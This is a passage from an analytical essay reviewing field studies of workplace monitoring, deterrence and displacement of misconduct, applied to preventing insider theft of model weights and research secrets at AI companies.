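The hospital trial described earlier measured conduct. Of the medical staff the hospital warned by email, 2% reoffended, compared with 40% of those it did not warn. The 90 repeat offenders in the unwarned group committed 326 further violations, an average of 3.6 each.

*MedPath's copy of the trial's registration* includes a sample of the email. The hospital names the patient and the date, tells the recipient that its privacy office is investigating a potential breach, and asks for answers to questions within five days. The recipient learns that the hospital can trace a single access to them within hours and intends to follow it up. Employees in the other group heard nothing after opening a record.

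The warning seems to have deterred employees far more than an arrest deterred the young offenders. One result measures conduct and the other beliefs, so they are not directly comparable, but a 6% change in perceived risk would be unlikely to produce a 95% reduction in repeat offenders. One likely reason for the difference is that an offender can put an arrest down to bad luck, whereas an email the same night suggests that the software checks every access. Anwar and Loughran found that people respond more to more informative signals. Another possible reason is that hospital staff risk their careers for little gain when they look at an acquaintance's file. The trial did not measure employees' beliefs, so it cannot confirm either explanation.

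The trial is registered as "a randomized trial", but the paper's title labels it "nonrandomized". Jiang and colleagues do not explain how the selection worked or compare the two groups' jobs and ages. If someone chose to warn the people who seemed least likely to reoffend, that choice would account for part of the difference between the groups, but it could account for most of it only if the predictions were extraordinarily accurate.

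The registration offers little reassurance. It gives the number of employees flagged, so at least that part was written after the data came in. According to DecenTrialz's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, the registration was last updated on 23 February 2022, seven weeks before the paper appeared. The registration also specifies a twelve-week outcome, whereas the paper counts violations until the end of July 2018. This discrepancy hardly matters, because 270 of the 326 repeat violations in the unwarned group came within 90 days, compared with four in the warned group. More strangely, the paper's methods section describes a test comparing hospitals' unreimbursed Medicaid costs, which evidently belongs to a different study.

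The monitoring vendor, Protenus, also had a stake in the result. It was the trial's lead sponsor, and Culbertson was the company's chief executive and co-founder. Protenus promoted the finding in a press release, *On-the-Spot Intervention 95% Effective in Reducing Healthcare Employees' Unauthorized Access* (2022). Researchers at two universities analysed the data, which did not identify staff or patients. A replication without the vendor would be valuable, but the difference between the groups is too large to dismiss because of the study's sponsor.

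The trial tested only specific deterrence. Everyone in it had already opened a record while the monitoring was running, so it had failed to deter them the first time. The trial cannot show how many of their colleagues the monitoring did deter. Gibbs warned that evidence for specific deterrence need not be evidence for general deterrence, or the reverse. Siponen and colleagues found only one information-security study designed to test specific deterrence, a field experiment by Kim, Lee and Kim (2020), *Deterrent effects of punishment and training on insider security threats*. Employees punished for falling for a phishing attack, a message that tricks people into unsafe actions, learned to avoid the next one. Falling for a trick is a mistake, so the experiment is weak evidence about deliberate misconduct.

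Mears and Stafford (*The Criminologist*, 2026) doubt that the distinction between specific and general deterrence is meaningful, because everyone has some personal and some second-hand experience of both being punished and escaping punishment. Personal and second-hand experience easily mix in a hospital, where a nurse who gets an alarming email may tell the whole ward. If some of those colleagues were in the unwarned group, the trial would understate the email's effect.

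### How deterrence fades

In *Police Crackdowns* (1990), the criminologist Lawrence Sherman distinguished initial deterrence, the fall in crime when a crackdown begins, from residual deterrence, the part of that fall that continues after the crackdown ends. Initial deterrence commonly decays. Both patterns make sense if people learn from experience. Offenders may overestimate the risk at first, then lower their estimate as they or their friends get away with crimes. After the extra police leave, offenders may take time to find out that the risk has dropped.

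The effect of an arrest on the perceived risk of being caught also fades. *Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating* (2026) examined the Pathways data and the Denver Youth Survey. People arrested recently had raised their estimate of the risk substantially, while the change was small and not statistically significant among those arrested earlier in the same reporting period. People apparently return gradually to their earlier beliefs. Kim, Lee and Kim (2018), in *Effect of Information Security Training and Services on Employees' Compliance*, similarly found that security training made employees less likely to open spam, but for no longer than three months.

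The longest record of decay under workplace monitoring comes from hand washing. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) examines hospitals that electronically tracked whether individual caregivers cleaned their hands. The study covered more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for over three years, according to WashU's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*. Compliance in health care averages less than 50%, according to Staats and colleagues.

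While monitoring continued, hand-washing compliance rose at first and then gradually declined. KevinMD's *Solving health care's hand-washing puzzle* (2018) reports that after three years compliance was back to its first-month level. The researchers calculated that at this pace it would take ten years to fall to its level before monitoring.

Several units stopped tracking individuals but kept recording soap dispenser use, which allowed Staats and colleagues to measure handwashing after the monitoring ended. Compliance fell below its level before the monitoring began, so no deterrent effect remained. Staff may have concluded that managers no longer cared, or the monitoring may have replaced their own reasons for washing their hands.

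Caregivers often skip hand washing because they are busy or forget, so part of the initial rise may have come from reminders, and part of the decline from fading attention. A person planning a theft is unlikely to forget that it is forbidden. The hand-washing results are therefore a better guide to how monitoring programmes lose their effect on compliance with routine rules than to how long a thief fears being caught. Even so, an AI company that announces new monitoring and never mentions it again should not assume the announcement will still deter anyone a year later.

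### Keeping the perceived risk high

Employees need some evidence that reviewers exist. A company could occasionally tell an employee that somebody had looked at a particular session and found nothing wrong. This would reach the honest majority, who would otherwise never hear from a reviewer, without accusing anyone. It might be more convincing than another reminder of the policy, because it shows what reviewers can see.

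Feedback on actual violations should come quickly. In the hospital's unwarned group, 88 of the 326 repeat violations took place within ten days of the employee's first. Monthly warnings from the privacy office would have come too late for many of them. Delay also lets employees get away with more violations, and the more they get away with, the less a single warning changes their estimate of the risk of being caught.

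Policing only one kind of violation would be risky. Anwar and Loughran found that an arrest for an aggressive crime also raised the perceived risk of being caught for crimes such as theft, though perhaps by slightly less. An AI company that reacts to every misuse of customer data but ignores employees who open model checkpoints they do not need may therefore lead them to think that checkpoints are the safer target.

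Checks deter more if staff cannot predict them. Suppose a company reviews all sessions in one week out of ten. If everyone knows the schedule, a thief can steal in the other nine weeks with no risk from the reviews. If the company picks the week at random and keeps it secret, every week has a 10% chance of being reviewed, and the company does the same amount of reviewing.

Uncertainty about the risk of being caught may itself deter misconduct. People generally prefer a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds, even when both are equally good on average. Loughran and colleagues report that, in the Pathways data, a low perceived risk deterred theft and other crimes committed for money more strongly among people who were less sure of their estimate. Sherman had argued that police who cannot make punishment likely everywhere should make it unpredictable.

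Unpredictability cannot make up for a lack of checks indefinitely, because people who break small rules and hear nothing will lower their estimates of the risk of being caught and may tell their colleagues. An employer can look for this by using an anonymous survey to ask staff how likely the company is to notice a given violation, then comparing their answers with the share of staged violations it detects. If the estimates are much lower than the true rate, the employer could deter more misconduct by making its reviews more visible. If they are much higher, deterrence may weaken if staff discover the true rate.

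## Field evidence on theft and rule-breaking at work

Only a few studies have measured theft or rule-breaking at work directly instead of asking employees about it. In most of them misconduct fell after monitoring began, though by very different amounts, and in two there was no clear effect.

### Theft by restaurant staff

The restaurant software described earlier searches sales records for six well-known scams. In the most common one, the "wagon wheel", a customer pays for a drink, and the server then moves it to the bill of a newly seated customer who has ordered the same thing. The server reprints the first bill without the drink and keeps the difference. In the other scams, the server cancels an item or marks it as free after the customer has paid for it. During the study, managers received a weekly report of each server's suspected thefts.

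Pierce and colleagues studied theft-monitoring software using data on 22,150 servers and bartenders in 38 US states between March 2010 and February 2012. The software detected an average of $108 of theft per restaurant per week, and adopting it reduced this amount by about $24, or 22%. In a typical week the software detected theft by 13% of servers, and adoption reduced that share by one to two percentage points.

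Most of the flagrant theft therefore continued, even though managers now knew who was responsible. Managers seem to have punished very few people. A few told the researchers that they had fired thieves, but most were reluctant, because the reports implicated a large share of their staff and new servers are expensive to train. Some also worried that accusations would cause resentment. Most appear to have just told their staff about the software, in announcements or casual conversations. The staffing records fit this account, since adopting the software did not make servers more likely to leave in the two weeks after a detected theft.

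Managers may also have responded to theft by giving extra shifts to servers they trusted. Servers with no detected theft before adoption worked 2.25 more hours a week afterwards, while the hours of known thieves did not change. If managers did assign shifts this way, servers who stole missed out on extra hours even where nobody was fired.

The reduction in detected theft grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third, whereas the effect on hand washing faded. But the researchers could not observe a third month at every restaurant, so the two figures come from different groups of restaurants. Three months is also too short to rule out a later decline.

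The results are unlikely to be due to chance. Pierce and colleagues randomly reassigned the adoption dates among the restaurants 60 times and repeated the analysis each time. For any given outcome, at most two of the reassignments produced a statistically significant effect. A more serious weakness is that servers may have switched to theft that the software cannot detect, such as taking food or bottles. Officials in an audit experiment by the economist Benjamin Olken similarly switched to a form of corruption that was harder to audit.

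### Why revenue rose much more than detected theft fell

After restaurants adopted the monitoring, weekly revenue rose by $2,975 per restaurant, or about 7%, which was more than 120 times the fall in detected theft. Sales of drinks, which servers steal most often, rose by $927. Casual restaurants keep about 3.5% of revenue as profit but have a margin of at least 60% on drinks, so the extra drink sales alone would have raised profits by about a third.

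One explanation for the extra revenue is that servers may have given up many thefts that the software never reported. It reports only flagrant cases, because the vendor preferred missing thefts to accusing innocent people. But this would account for all the extra revenue only if the average server, who worked 22 hours a week, had stopped stealing about $190 a week.

Servers may also have sold more. They live largely on tips, which averaged 14.8% of the bill, so a server who stops stealing can recover some of the income by selling another round of drinks or giving better service. The average tip rose by 0.3 percentage points, which suggests that service improved. But this explanation also requires some hidden theft. Tips rose by roughly $580 a week per restaurant on these figures, so if servers were only replacing lost income, they must have given up about 24 times as much theft as the software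 measured.

Neither explanation fits all the numbers. Less hidden theft and better selling should both raise recorded sales per hour worked, but these rose by only about $2 in the analysis of individual servers. For 15.5 servers working 22 hours each, that is about $690 a week, less than a quarter of the increase in revenue. Much of the rest may come from the additional hours that some servers worked. This rough calculation from averages suggests that the $2,975 is a poor estimate of how much staff had been stealing.

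In the published version of the study, Pierce and colleagues also consider whether honest servers worked harder because the restaurant now seemed fairer, and whether staff believed that managers were watching everything more closely. Managers may also have had more time for customers. In *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*, from Washington University in St. Louis, Pierce argues that the software reduces managers' need to use cameras and constantly watch employees.

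The restaurants started receiving weekly rankings of their servers' productivity at the same time as the theft reports. Bartenders were covered by the theft reports but not the rankings, and their sales and tips rose too, so the rankings probably do not explain most of the improvement. There were far fewer bartenders than servers, and the evidence that theft fell was weaker among them.

Flagrant theft fell by about a fifth, which is the most reliable finding but also the smallest. Hidden theft probably fell by more in dollars, but the amount is unknown.

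### Employees who respond and employees who don't

The restaurant study measured the effect of stricter monitoring. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) instead varied how often a company seemed to check the work of call-centre employees who asked the public for donations. Callers earned more if more people agreed to give, so they had a reason to invent pledges. The company phoned some of the supposed donors to check. During the experiment, it kept checking but told callers about only some of the false pledges it found. The researchers could therefore count false pledges even when callers had reason to think that the company rarely checked.

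A significant fraction of the callers invented more pledges when checks seemed rarer. Economists call such people "rational cheaters" because they cheat when they expect to gain more than they risk. But a substantial proportion of callers did not respond to the change. Whether callers responded was related to how well they thought the employer treated its staff.

Because the company changed the monitoring as part of an experiment, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the restaurant study. However, it comes from a single employer, and a false pledge is a minor fraud. The study also shows that an average may reveal little about individuals. Suppose 100 callers each invent one pledge a week. If 30 of them start inventing five when checks become rare, the total rises from 100 to 220, even though the other 70 have not changed their behaviour.

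An employer usually can't tell in advance which employees monitoring will deter. Some would never cheat and others will cheat whatever the risk, so monitoring deters neither group. At an AI company, the second group could be very small and still do most of the damage, because one theft of model weights does more harm than hundreds of false expense claims.

Employers can also affect misconduct by changing what workers gain from it. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* examined more than 6,500 calls to donors by over 80 workers under different pay schemes. Workers whose pay depended on outperforming their colleagues were more productive than workers on a fixed wage, but the competition also caused considerable cheating and sabotage. A company that introduced competitive pay and new monitoring at the same time might see misconduct rise and wrongly blame the monitoring.

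### Checks without consequences

In 1996 each of the 33 public hospitals run by the city of Buenos Aires bought its own supplies. Schargrodsky, Mera and Weinschelbaum (2000), in *Transparencia y rendición de cuentas en los hospitales públicos de América Latina*, analysed 1,850 purchases of 15 standard products, such as saline solution and X-ray film. The highest price paid for a product was on average 4.8 times the lowest, and hospital size and order size explained only about 4% of the variation. Corruption could explain some of the rest, because a purchasing officer can accept an inflated price in return for a share of the supplier's profit.

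On 9 September the city's health department ordered the hospitals to report what they paid. From 7 October it regularly sent every hospital a comparison that highlighted which had paid the most and the least for each product. *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003) found that prices fell by 15% during the first nine months. They then rose, but stayed 10% below their original level.

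Savedoff (2008), in *The impact of information and accountability on hospital procurement corruption*, points out that prices had already fallen in September, before the first comparison went out, so honest officers using the comparisons to find cheaper suppliers cannot explain that fall. Officers seem to have changed their purchasing because they expected someone to look at the prices. Some may have stopped taking kickbacks and others may just have tried harder to find a good price, but Schargrodsky and colleagues' data cannot separate the two.

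Savedoff attributes the later increase to a lack of consequences. When the comparisons showed that a hospital was overpaying, nobody investigated or reprimanded the officers or subjected them to extra scrutiny. That fits the evidence that people lower their estimate of the risk when they get away with something. But a general change in the market for medical supplies could also have affected the results. The policy began at every hospital at once, which left no unmonitored hospitals for comparison, and the price data start only in August 1996, barely a month before the policy began.

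Di Tella and Schargrodsky also asked whether better-paid purchasing officers were less corrupt, since dismissal is a more severe punishment for an officer with an unusually good salary. Wages made no difference in the first phase, when officers could expect the most intense auditing. In the last phase, when auditing was moderate, 10% higher wages were associated with prices at least 2% lower. Di Tella and Schargrodsky consider this consistent with Becker and George Stigler's model of bribery, in which a good salary discourages an official from taking bribes only if there is some chance of losing the job, and adds little if the official already expects to be caught.

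The evidence for the effect of wages is weaker than the evidence for the fall in prices. In an earlier analysis, Schargrodsky and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of wages, and suggested this might be because officers saw no chance of punishment. If the later result is right, the high salaries at AI companies should help deter theft, but only as long as staff believe somebody is checking.

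### Small penalties that always follow

Seva Mandir, an Indian charity, made the consequences of teacher absence automatic at its schools in rural Rajasthan. Each school has only one teacher, so it closes when the teacher is absent. Before monitoring began, teachers were absent 44% of the time. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) describes how the charity gave cameras to 57 randomly selected schools in September 2003. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera stamped the date and time on each picture. A day counted if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children.

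Teachers with a camera earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten days' work, plus 50 rupees (about $1.15) for each further day. Teachers at 56 comparison schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month. The charity reminded them that it could dismiss them for repeated absence, but it fired no one during the study.

Over the next 30 months, teachers were absent 21% of the time at the schools with cameras and 42% at the others. Researchers measured absence in both groups through unannounced monthly visits, so teachers could not have produced the difference by faking photographs. Teachers in the comparison schools knew about the programme and might have skipped work more because they resented missing out on the bonus, which would have exaggerated the programme's effect. But their absence rate hardly differed from the original 44%, so any such exaggeration was probably not large.

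The comparison teachers officially faced a far harsher penalty, dismissal, but the threat was empty. A teacher with a camera lost $1.15 for almost every absence, because the photographs showed who was absent and the pay formula left no decision to a manager.

However, the charity introduced the cameras together with the new pay formula, so this does not show that the cameras alone deterred anyone. Duflo and colleagues separated the two effects by looking at attendance around the end of the month. A teacher who has worked only four days by then may no longer be able to reach ten, so working the remaining days earns no extra money, although the camera is still there. On the first day of the next month, attendance starts to count towards the bonus again. If the camera drove attendance, teachers would behave much the same before and after that date.

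The teachers responded strongly to the money. The researchers used this pattern to build a model of how teachers decide whether to work, and found that a 10% larger bonus would increase attendance by 2% to 3%. When they set the bonus to zero, the model closely predicted attendance at the schools without cameras, so the financial incentive can explain the entire difference between the groups. The charity could not have paid by the day without the cameras, but there is no sign that being photographed affected attendance apart from the pay.

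The effects of checking and pay are also hard to separate among hospital staff in Buenos Aires. In a survey by Schargrodsky and others, doctors estimated that their colleagues missed about 4% of their working time through whole-day absences and 15% by skipping hours on days they came in. Whole-day absences are easier to notice, and only they could cost staff an attendance bonus worth up to 15% of pay. Either difference could explain why they accounted for less of the missed time.

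### Monitoring that made no clear difference

In *Do Internal Controls Mitigate Employee Theft in Chain Organizations?*, Chen and Sandino (2008) compared cash shortages at US convenience stores in 2003 and 2004. They found no direct link between shortages and the share of expenses a chain spent on security, such as cameras and guards. Shortages were smaller at stores with more hours of labour, where employees were less often alone. A one-standard-deviation increase in labour hours was associated with about 26% less theft.

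This comparison between stores is observational, so it could easily hide an effect of security spending. Chains that suffer more theft have more reason to buy cameras, and the cameras may have brought high losses down to the average. Some of the data do suggest a benefit, since high staff turnover was less strongly associated with theft at chains that spent more on security. Spending is also a crude measure of employees' risk of being caught, because a chain can buy many cameras without changing that risk much. In the employee-theft survey described earlier, about a third of retail staff admitted stealing, but according to Chen and Sandino, employers caught only about 5% of their workforce.

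Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, studied 2,224 officers in Washington, D.C., some of whom the police department had randomly selected to wear cameras. The cameras had very small and statistically insignificant effects on the use of force and on complaints from the public. With so many officers, the trial should have detected any large effect.

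The cameras may have deterred misconduct without the comparison showing it. Officers often attend incidents together, so a colleague's camera would have filmed many of those who had none. If being filmed restrained both groups, their results would look similar. An officer who knows that a recording exists may also report a use of force that would otherwise have gone unmentioned, which could hide a real decline in the reported figures.

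Other explanations imply that the cameras actually deterred very little. Police departments record far more footage than supervisors can watch, so officers may have expected nobody to look at theirs unless someone complained. Bystanders were already filming them with phones. Officers also often decide to use force within seconds and under stress, which leaves little time to think about a later investigation. Those who believe their actions are lawful may see a recording as protection.

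An average of zero could also combine opposite reactions, since some experiments have found that monitoring makes people cheat more. The Washington trial does not show which of these explanations is right. The stress explanation applies least to insider theft, which usually takes planning. Unwatched footage is a closer parallel, because a technology company's logs can also grow much faster than its security team can read them.

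### What the successful programmes had in common

| Setting | What staff could expect after a violation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | A manager would know, but would rarely dismiss them | 22% less detected theft |
| Buenos Aires hospitals | The health department would know, but would do nothing | Prices fell by 15%, then recovered by a third |
| Indian schools | Automatic loss of pay | Absence fell by half |
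| Washington police | Little, unless someone looked at the footage | No detectable effect |

The successful programmes dealt with frequent misconduct. Servers handle bills all evening, hospitals buy supplies throughout the year, and a teacher decides every morning whether to go to work. People who face the same choice this often soon notice that the risk has changed. Deterrence is also easier to measure where violations are common, which may partly explain the pattern.

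The loss was also measurable, because each employer had a record of sales, prices or attendance that would show a problem even if nobody suspected a particular person. Body cameras produce plenty of evidence, but someone has to watch the footage and judge whether the officer's conduct was justified, which takes much longer than noticing that one hospital paid twice as much as another for the same needles.

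Finally, somebody responded to what the monitoring showed, and a mild response could be enough. The restaurant managers mostly just let staff know that they could see the thefts, and the hospital in the email trial asked each employee about one specific patient record. In Buenos Aires, where officials never followed up, part of the improvement disappeared within about a year. The contrast with the Indian schools, where attendance remained higher for two and a half years, suggests that a reliable response helps monitoring keep its effect. These are only a few studies, and they differ in many other ways, so the pattern is plausible but untested.

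Most of these conditions don't hold for the theft of model weights. An employee may consider it only once in a career, and so never learn from experience how the company reacts. No stock count or sales report will reveal the loss. A manager's response would come too late, and dismissal may matter little to someone who already planned to leave.

The minor violations that may precede such a theft are more like the conduct in these studies than the theft itself is. Employees may repeatedly open checkpoints they do not need, share passwords or copy internal files to personal laptops, and a company can count these acts in its logs and ask about them the same day. It could test whether the reviews work by introducing them to teams at different times and in random order. A fall in careless copying would be only indirect evidence about theft, because a competent thief has good reason to avoid minor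 violations that attract attention.

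## Displacement to unmonitored channels

Displacement occurs when misconduct moves to another channel, time, target or method because the employer has started monitoring the old one. For example, a restaurant server might give up the scams that monitoring software can detect and start taking bottles home instead. If all the misconduct moves, the employer loses as much as before and has also paid for the monitoring.

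### Forms of displacement

Criminologists usually distinguish six forms, according to what changes.

| What changes | Example at work |
|---|---|
| Time | A warehouse worker steals at night, when nobody watches the cameras |
| Place | The worker steals from the loading bay instead of the stockroom |
| Target | A nurse stops opening a celebrity's file, which the hospital checks closely, and opens a neighbour's |
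| Method | A server takes bottles home instead of cancelling drinks on the till |
| Offence | A salesperson stops stealing cash and starts padding expense claims |
| Offender | A company dismisses a thief and a colleague takes over the scam |

Offender displacement can happen even when monitoring deters the original person completely. It is most likely when the demand comes from outside, because a buyer can approach another employee if the first one refuses.

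Misconduct can also fall where nobody has added any monitoring, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. The hidden Lojack transmitters, for example, also protected cars that did not carry one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives two reasons for diffusion. Offenders don't know how far the extra risk extends, and they overestimate how much harder the offence has become. A nurse who gets an email about one patient's record may also stop looking up colleagues' addresses, even though the hospital has never checked those lookups.

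Monitoring can move some misconduct to an unwatched channel and also deter misconduct that was already happening there. If it leads ten employees to switch to the unwatched channel and ten others to stop their misconduct there, the total in that channel does not change, and an employer would wrongly conclude that the monitoring had no side effects.

### Measuring displacement

In 2003 the criminologists Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson proposed a measure called the weighted displacement quotient. It needs counts of offences before and after the change in three areas: the watched area A, an adjacent area B to which offences might move, and a control area C that is far enough away to be unaffected. The formula is

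WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

where 0 marks the count before and 1 the count after. Dividing by C removes trends that affect all three areas.

Suppose offences in the watched area fall from 100 to 60, those in the adjacent area rise from 50 to 60, and those in the control area stay at 200. The numerator is 60/200 − 50/200 = 0.05 and the denominator is 60/200 − 100/200 = −0.20, so the quotient is −0.25. The watched area had 40 fewer offences and the adjacent area had 10 more, so a quarter of the gain was displaced, leaving a net reduction of 30.

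A quotient of −1 means displacement cancelled the whole gain, and anything lower means the programme made matters worse overall. A positive quotient indicates diffusion. These interpretations apply only if the watched area improved relative to the control area, because otherwise there is no gain to displace.

The quotient depends heavily on the control area. If offences there had fallen from 200 to 160, the same counts in the other two areas would give a quotient of −1. Without the programme, offences would then be expected to fall to 80 in the watched area and 40 in the adjacent area, so the programme would have prevented only 20 offences in the watched area and added 20 in the adjacent one.

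A rise in violations in an adjacent channel can also be due to chance. If violations occur independently and average 50 a year, the counts for two years will differ by 10 or more about a third of the time. An employer who saw the count rise from 50 to 60 could not be confident that misconduct had moved there.

A workplace version of the quotient has a worse problem. The employer by definition watches the adjacent channel less, so its records will miss much of any increase in misconduct there. A stock check that covers the whole building would avoid this.

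### Evaluations of crime prevention

People often assume that blocking one crime just causes another, an effect called displacement. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, or measures such as locks, lighting and cameras that make a crime harder or riskier. Many of the evaluations looked for displacement in several ways. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists the results in a table.

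| Type | Times examined | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Overall, diffusion was as common as displacement. Guerette and Bowers could compare the size of the effects in 13 of the studies, and where crime moved nearby, the amount that moved tended to be smaller than the reduction. Reviews of policing have reached similar conclusions. In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) call displacement "far from inevitable" and diffusion the more likely result, although an evidence map by the research organisation 3ie gives their review a low confidence rating. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control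 benefits*, which covers larger areas, also found that displacement was not common.

These results are less reassuring for employers than they look, because the high rate of diffusion comes mostly from examinations of spatial effects, which make up nearly half of the table. For the other four types together, evaluators observed displacement in 28% of examinations and diffusion in only 17%. An insider trying to avoid monitoring is more likely to change method or target than location, but evaluators looked for a change of method only 49 times.

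A 26% rate of displacement means that 26% of the findings pointed to displacement, not that 26% of the prevented crime went elsewhere. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each piece of evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the results are only a general guide. Evaluators can also miss displacement entirely if offenders switch to something harder to detect, such as internet fraud, and a careful insider would make that kind of switch.

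Some of the individual cases are closer to office crime. New identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, and researchers found no sign of displacement to the crimes they considered plausible substitutes. In New York and Los Angeles, tighter security at cash machines reduced crime at the machines without any evident rise in other robberies. In both cases, the alternatives were presumably harder or more dangerous than the crime that had become difficult.

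### Audits of village roads

The best evidence from inside organisations comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), a study of 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with government money. Before construction began, officials in a randomly selected group of villages learned that government auditors were certain to examine the project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4%.

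To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig samples out of the finished roads and estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained. Surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken counted the difference between what a village reported spending and what the road appeared to have cost as missing money. It came to about 28% in villages without the guaranteed audit and 19% in those with it. Across his analyses, Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points.

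The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction, because the effect was about the same whether auditors visited a village during construction or only afterwards, when they could no longer correct anything. Officials also did not just move the theft to the smaller works that accompanied the roads, since the reduction was nine points when Olken included those works.

But officials did change whom they hired. Relatives of village government members were eight percentage points more likely to get paid work on the project in audited villages than in others, and relatives of the project head were 14 points more likely. These are large effects, since only 30% of households had anyone working on the project. The auditors examined accounts and inspected the road, but did not check whether the workers were related to officials.

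Olken regards this as suggestive evidence that officials replaced one form of corruption with another. Officials profit less from hiring relatives than from stealing the money, which would explain why they did less of it when stealing was safer. He also notes that the hiring may have been innocent, since officials who expected an audit may have wanted a better road and trusted their relatives to work harder. Even if the hiring was entirely corrupt, the village got labour for its money, so the hiring probably offset only part of the reduction in theft.

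Another of Olken's results suggests that officials were avoiding scrutiny well before he arrived. In villages without the guaranteed audit, reported prices were almost exactly right and all the missing money was in the quantities. Anyone can check the price of gravel at a local supplier, but checking the quantity means digging up the road. A before-and-after comparison would miss this kind of avoidance because it detects only changes in channel, and these offenders chose the poorly watched one from the start.

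### Inspections of Philippine imports

Displacement can also be large enough to cancel the benefit. In *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, Yang (2008) studied importers who evaded customs duties in the Philippines. The government paid private firms to inspect shipments from nine places, mostly in East and Southeast Asia, before they left, but exempted shipments worth less than $5,000. Importers avoided inspection by splitting large shipments or understating their value. In 1990 the government lowered the threshold to $2,500 and then to $500. Imports from other countries did not need inspection, so Yang could use them as a comparison group.

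The lower threshold made the exemption harder to exploit, but importers sent more goods through export processing zones, which charge no duty. The shift amounted to 2.7% of all imports from the affected countries, and Yang could not rule out that total duty avoidance had stayed the same. This does not show that it did stay the same, since an imprecise estimate is also compatible with a modest fall.

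Yang's model explains who switches. An importer who smuggles a share s of its goods gains

D·s − g·s² − F

where D is the duty on all its imports, g determines how quickly the risks and bribes grow as it smuggles more, and F is the fixed cost of setting up the method. The best choice of s is D/2g, which leaves a profit of D²/4g − F.

Suppose splitting shipments has no fixed cost and a g of 100, while the zones have a fixed cost of 10 and a g of 80. Inspections then raise g for splitting to 200.

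| | Large importer (D = 100) | Small importer (D = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from splitting, before | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| Profit from splitting, after | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| Profit from using the zones | 21.3 | −2.2 |
| Share smuggled before | 50% | 25% |
| Share smuggled after | 63% | 13% |

Both importers split shipments at first. After the reform, the small one continues to do so and smuggles half as much, but the large one pays the fixed cost of using the zones and ends up smuggling more than before. The zones always offered lower running costs, and the inspections gave the large importer a reason to pay the fixed cost. As this predicts, Yang found that displacement was greater for goods with high tariffs and large import volumes. The tariff result also counts against the more innocent explanation that importers merely wanted to avoid inspection delays, because the delay does not depend on the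 tariff.

The same logic could apply to employees. Monitoring one channel would reduce petty theft by people who don't think another method is worth the trouble, while those with the most to gain would look for one. An employer who counted incidents would see a clear success, even if most of the losses continued.

### Tasks that nobody checks

Monitoring one part of a job can also affect the rest of it. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* (2016), Michèle Belot and Marina Schröder hired students to identify euro coins. They checked some of the students' work and penalised mistakes, but did not monitor whether students were punctual or stole coins. Checking improved accuracy only when the penalties were harsh, but made students considerably less punctual either way. About 10% of the students stole, and the checks did not change that.

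The lateness may have been displacement, if students saved effort where nobody was checking, but Belot and Schröder think students were retaliating because they felt distrusted. The theft result is more useful here, because students could steal unwatched throughout and monitoring their accuracy did not push them to do so. A likely reason is that stealing a coin does not spare students the extra effort of working carefully, and misconduct tends to shift to another form when that form serves the same purpose.

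### When misconduct moves

Three conditions make displacement likely: the motive persists, the person knows an alternative, and switching is cheap.

Whether offenders switch targets depends partly on their motive. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security, whereas career criminals and people who steal for money are more likely to look for another target. Employees who are curious about one acquaintance, as many in the hospital email trial seem to have been, have little reason to open a stranger's file instead. An employee who steals because of debt still needs money after the company starts monitoring the till, and may look for another way to take it.

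Offenders also prefer alternatives that resemble what they already know, since unfamiliar places and methods take more effort and carry more risk. Displaced misconduct is therefore most likely to move to familiar systems, so a company that starts monitoring one database should look first at the other systems its users open every day.

People can learn new ways around monitoring, and enforcement can speed this up. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* describes a campaign against illegal fish sales in which the government tried monitoring more often to stop sellers from shifting their sales to other times. This backfired because each inspection gave sellers another chance to see how inspectors worked, so they learned faster and cheated more effectively. Employees might learn in the same way from alerts that always follow one kind of act and never another.

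Switching routes takes money, time and skill, and it carries the risks of asking someone for help and of being caught on the new route. In the earlier example, a buyer offers an employee $1 million for model weights. If punishment would cost the employee $3 million, a monitored route with a 50% risk of punishment has an expected cost of $1.5 million, which is more than the offer. Another route with a 5% risk and a set-up cost of $200,000 has an expected cost of only $350,000, so the theft is still profitable. Raising the risk on the monitored route to 90% would not change this, because the employee can use the other route, where the company would have to raise the risk to about 27% to make the theft unprofitable.

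For an employee who knows all the routes, deterrence therefore depends on the one with the lowest combined risk and effort. Most employees do not know them all, which is another reason for a company to keep the details of its monitoring vague.

### Model weights and research secrets

AI companies have two kinds of valuable information, and a thief can switch channels much more easily with one than with the other. Model weights are the harder kind because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a terabyte in size and would take about 22 hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second. A thief cannot memorise the weights and would gain little from copying a small part of them, so the file has to leave the company's machines by one of a limited number of routes.

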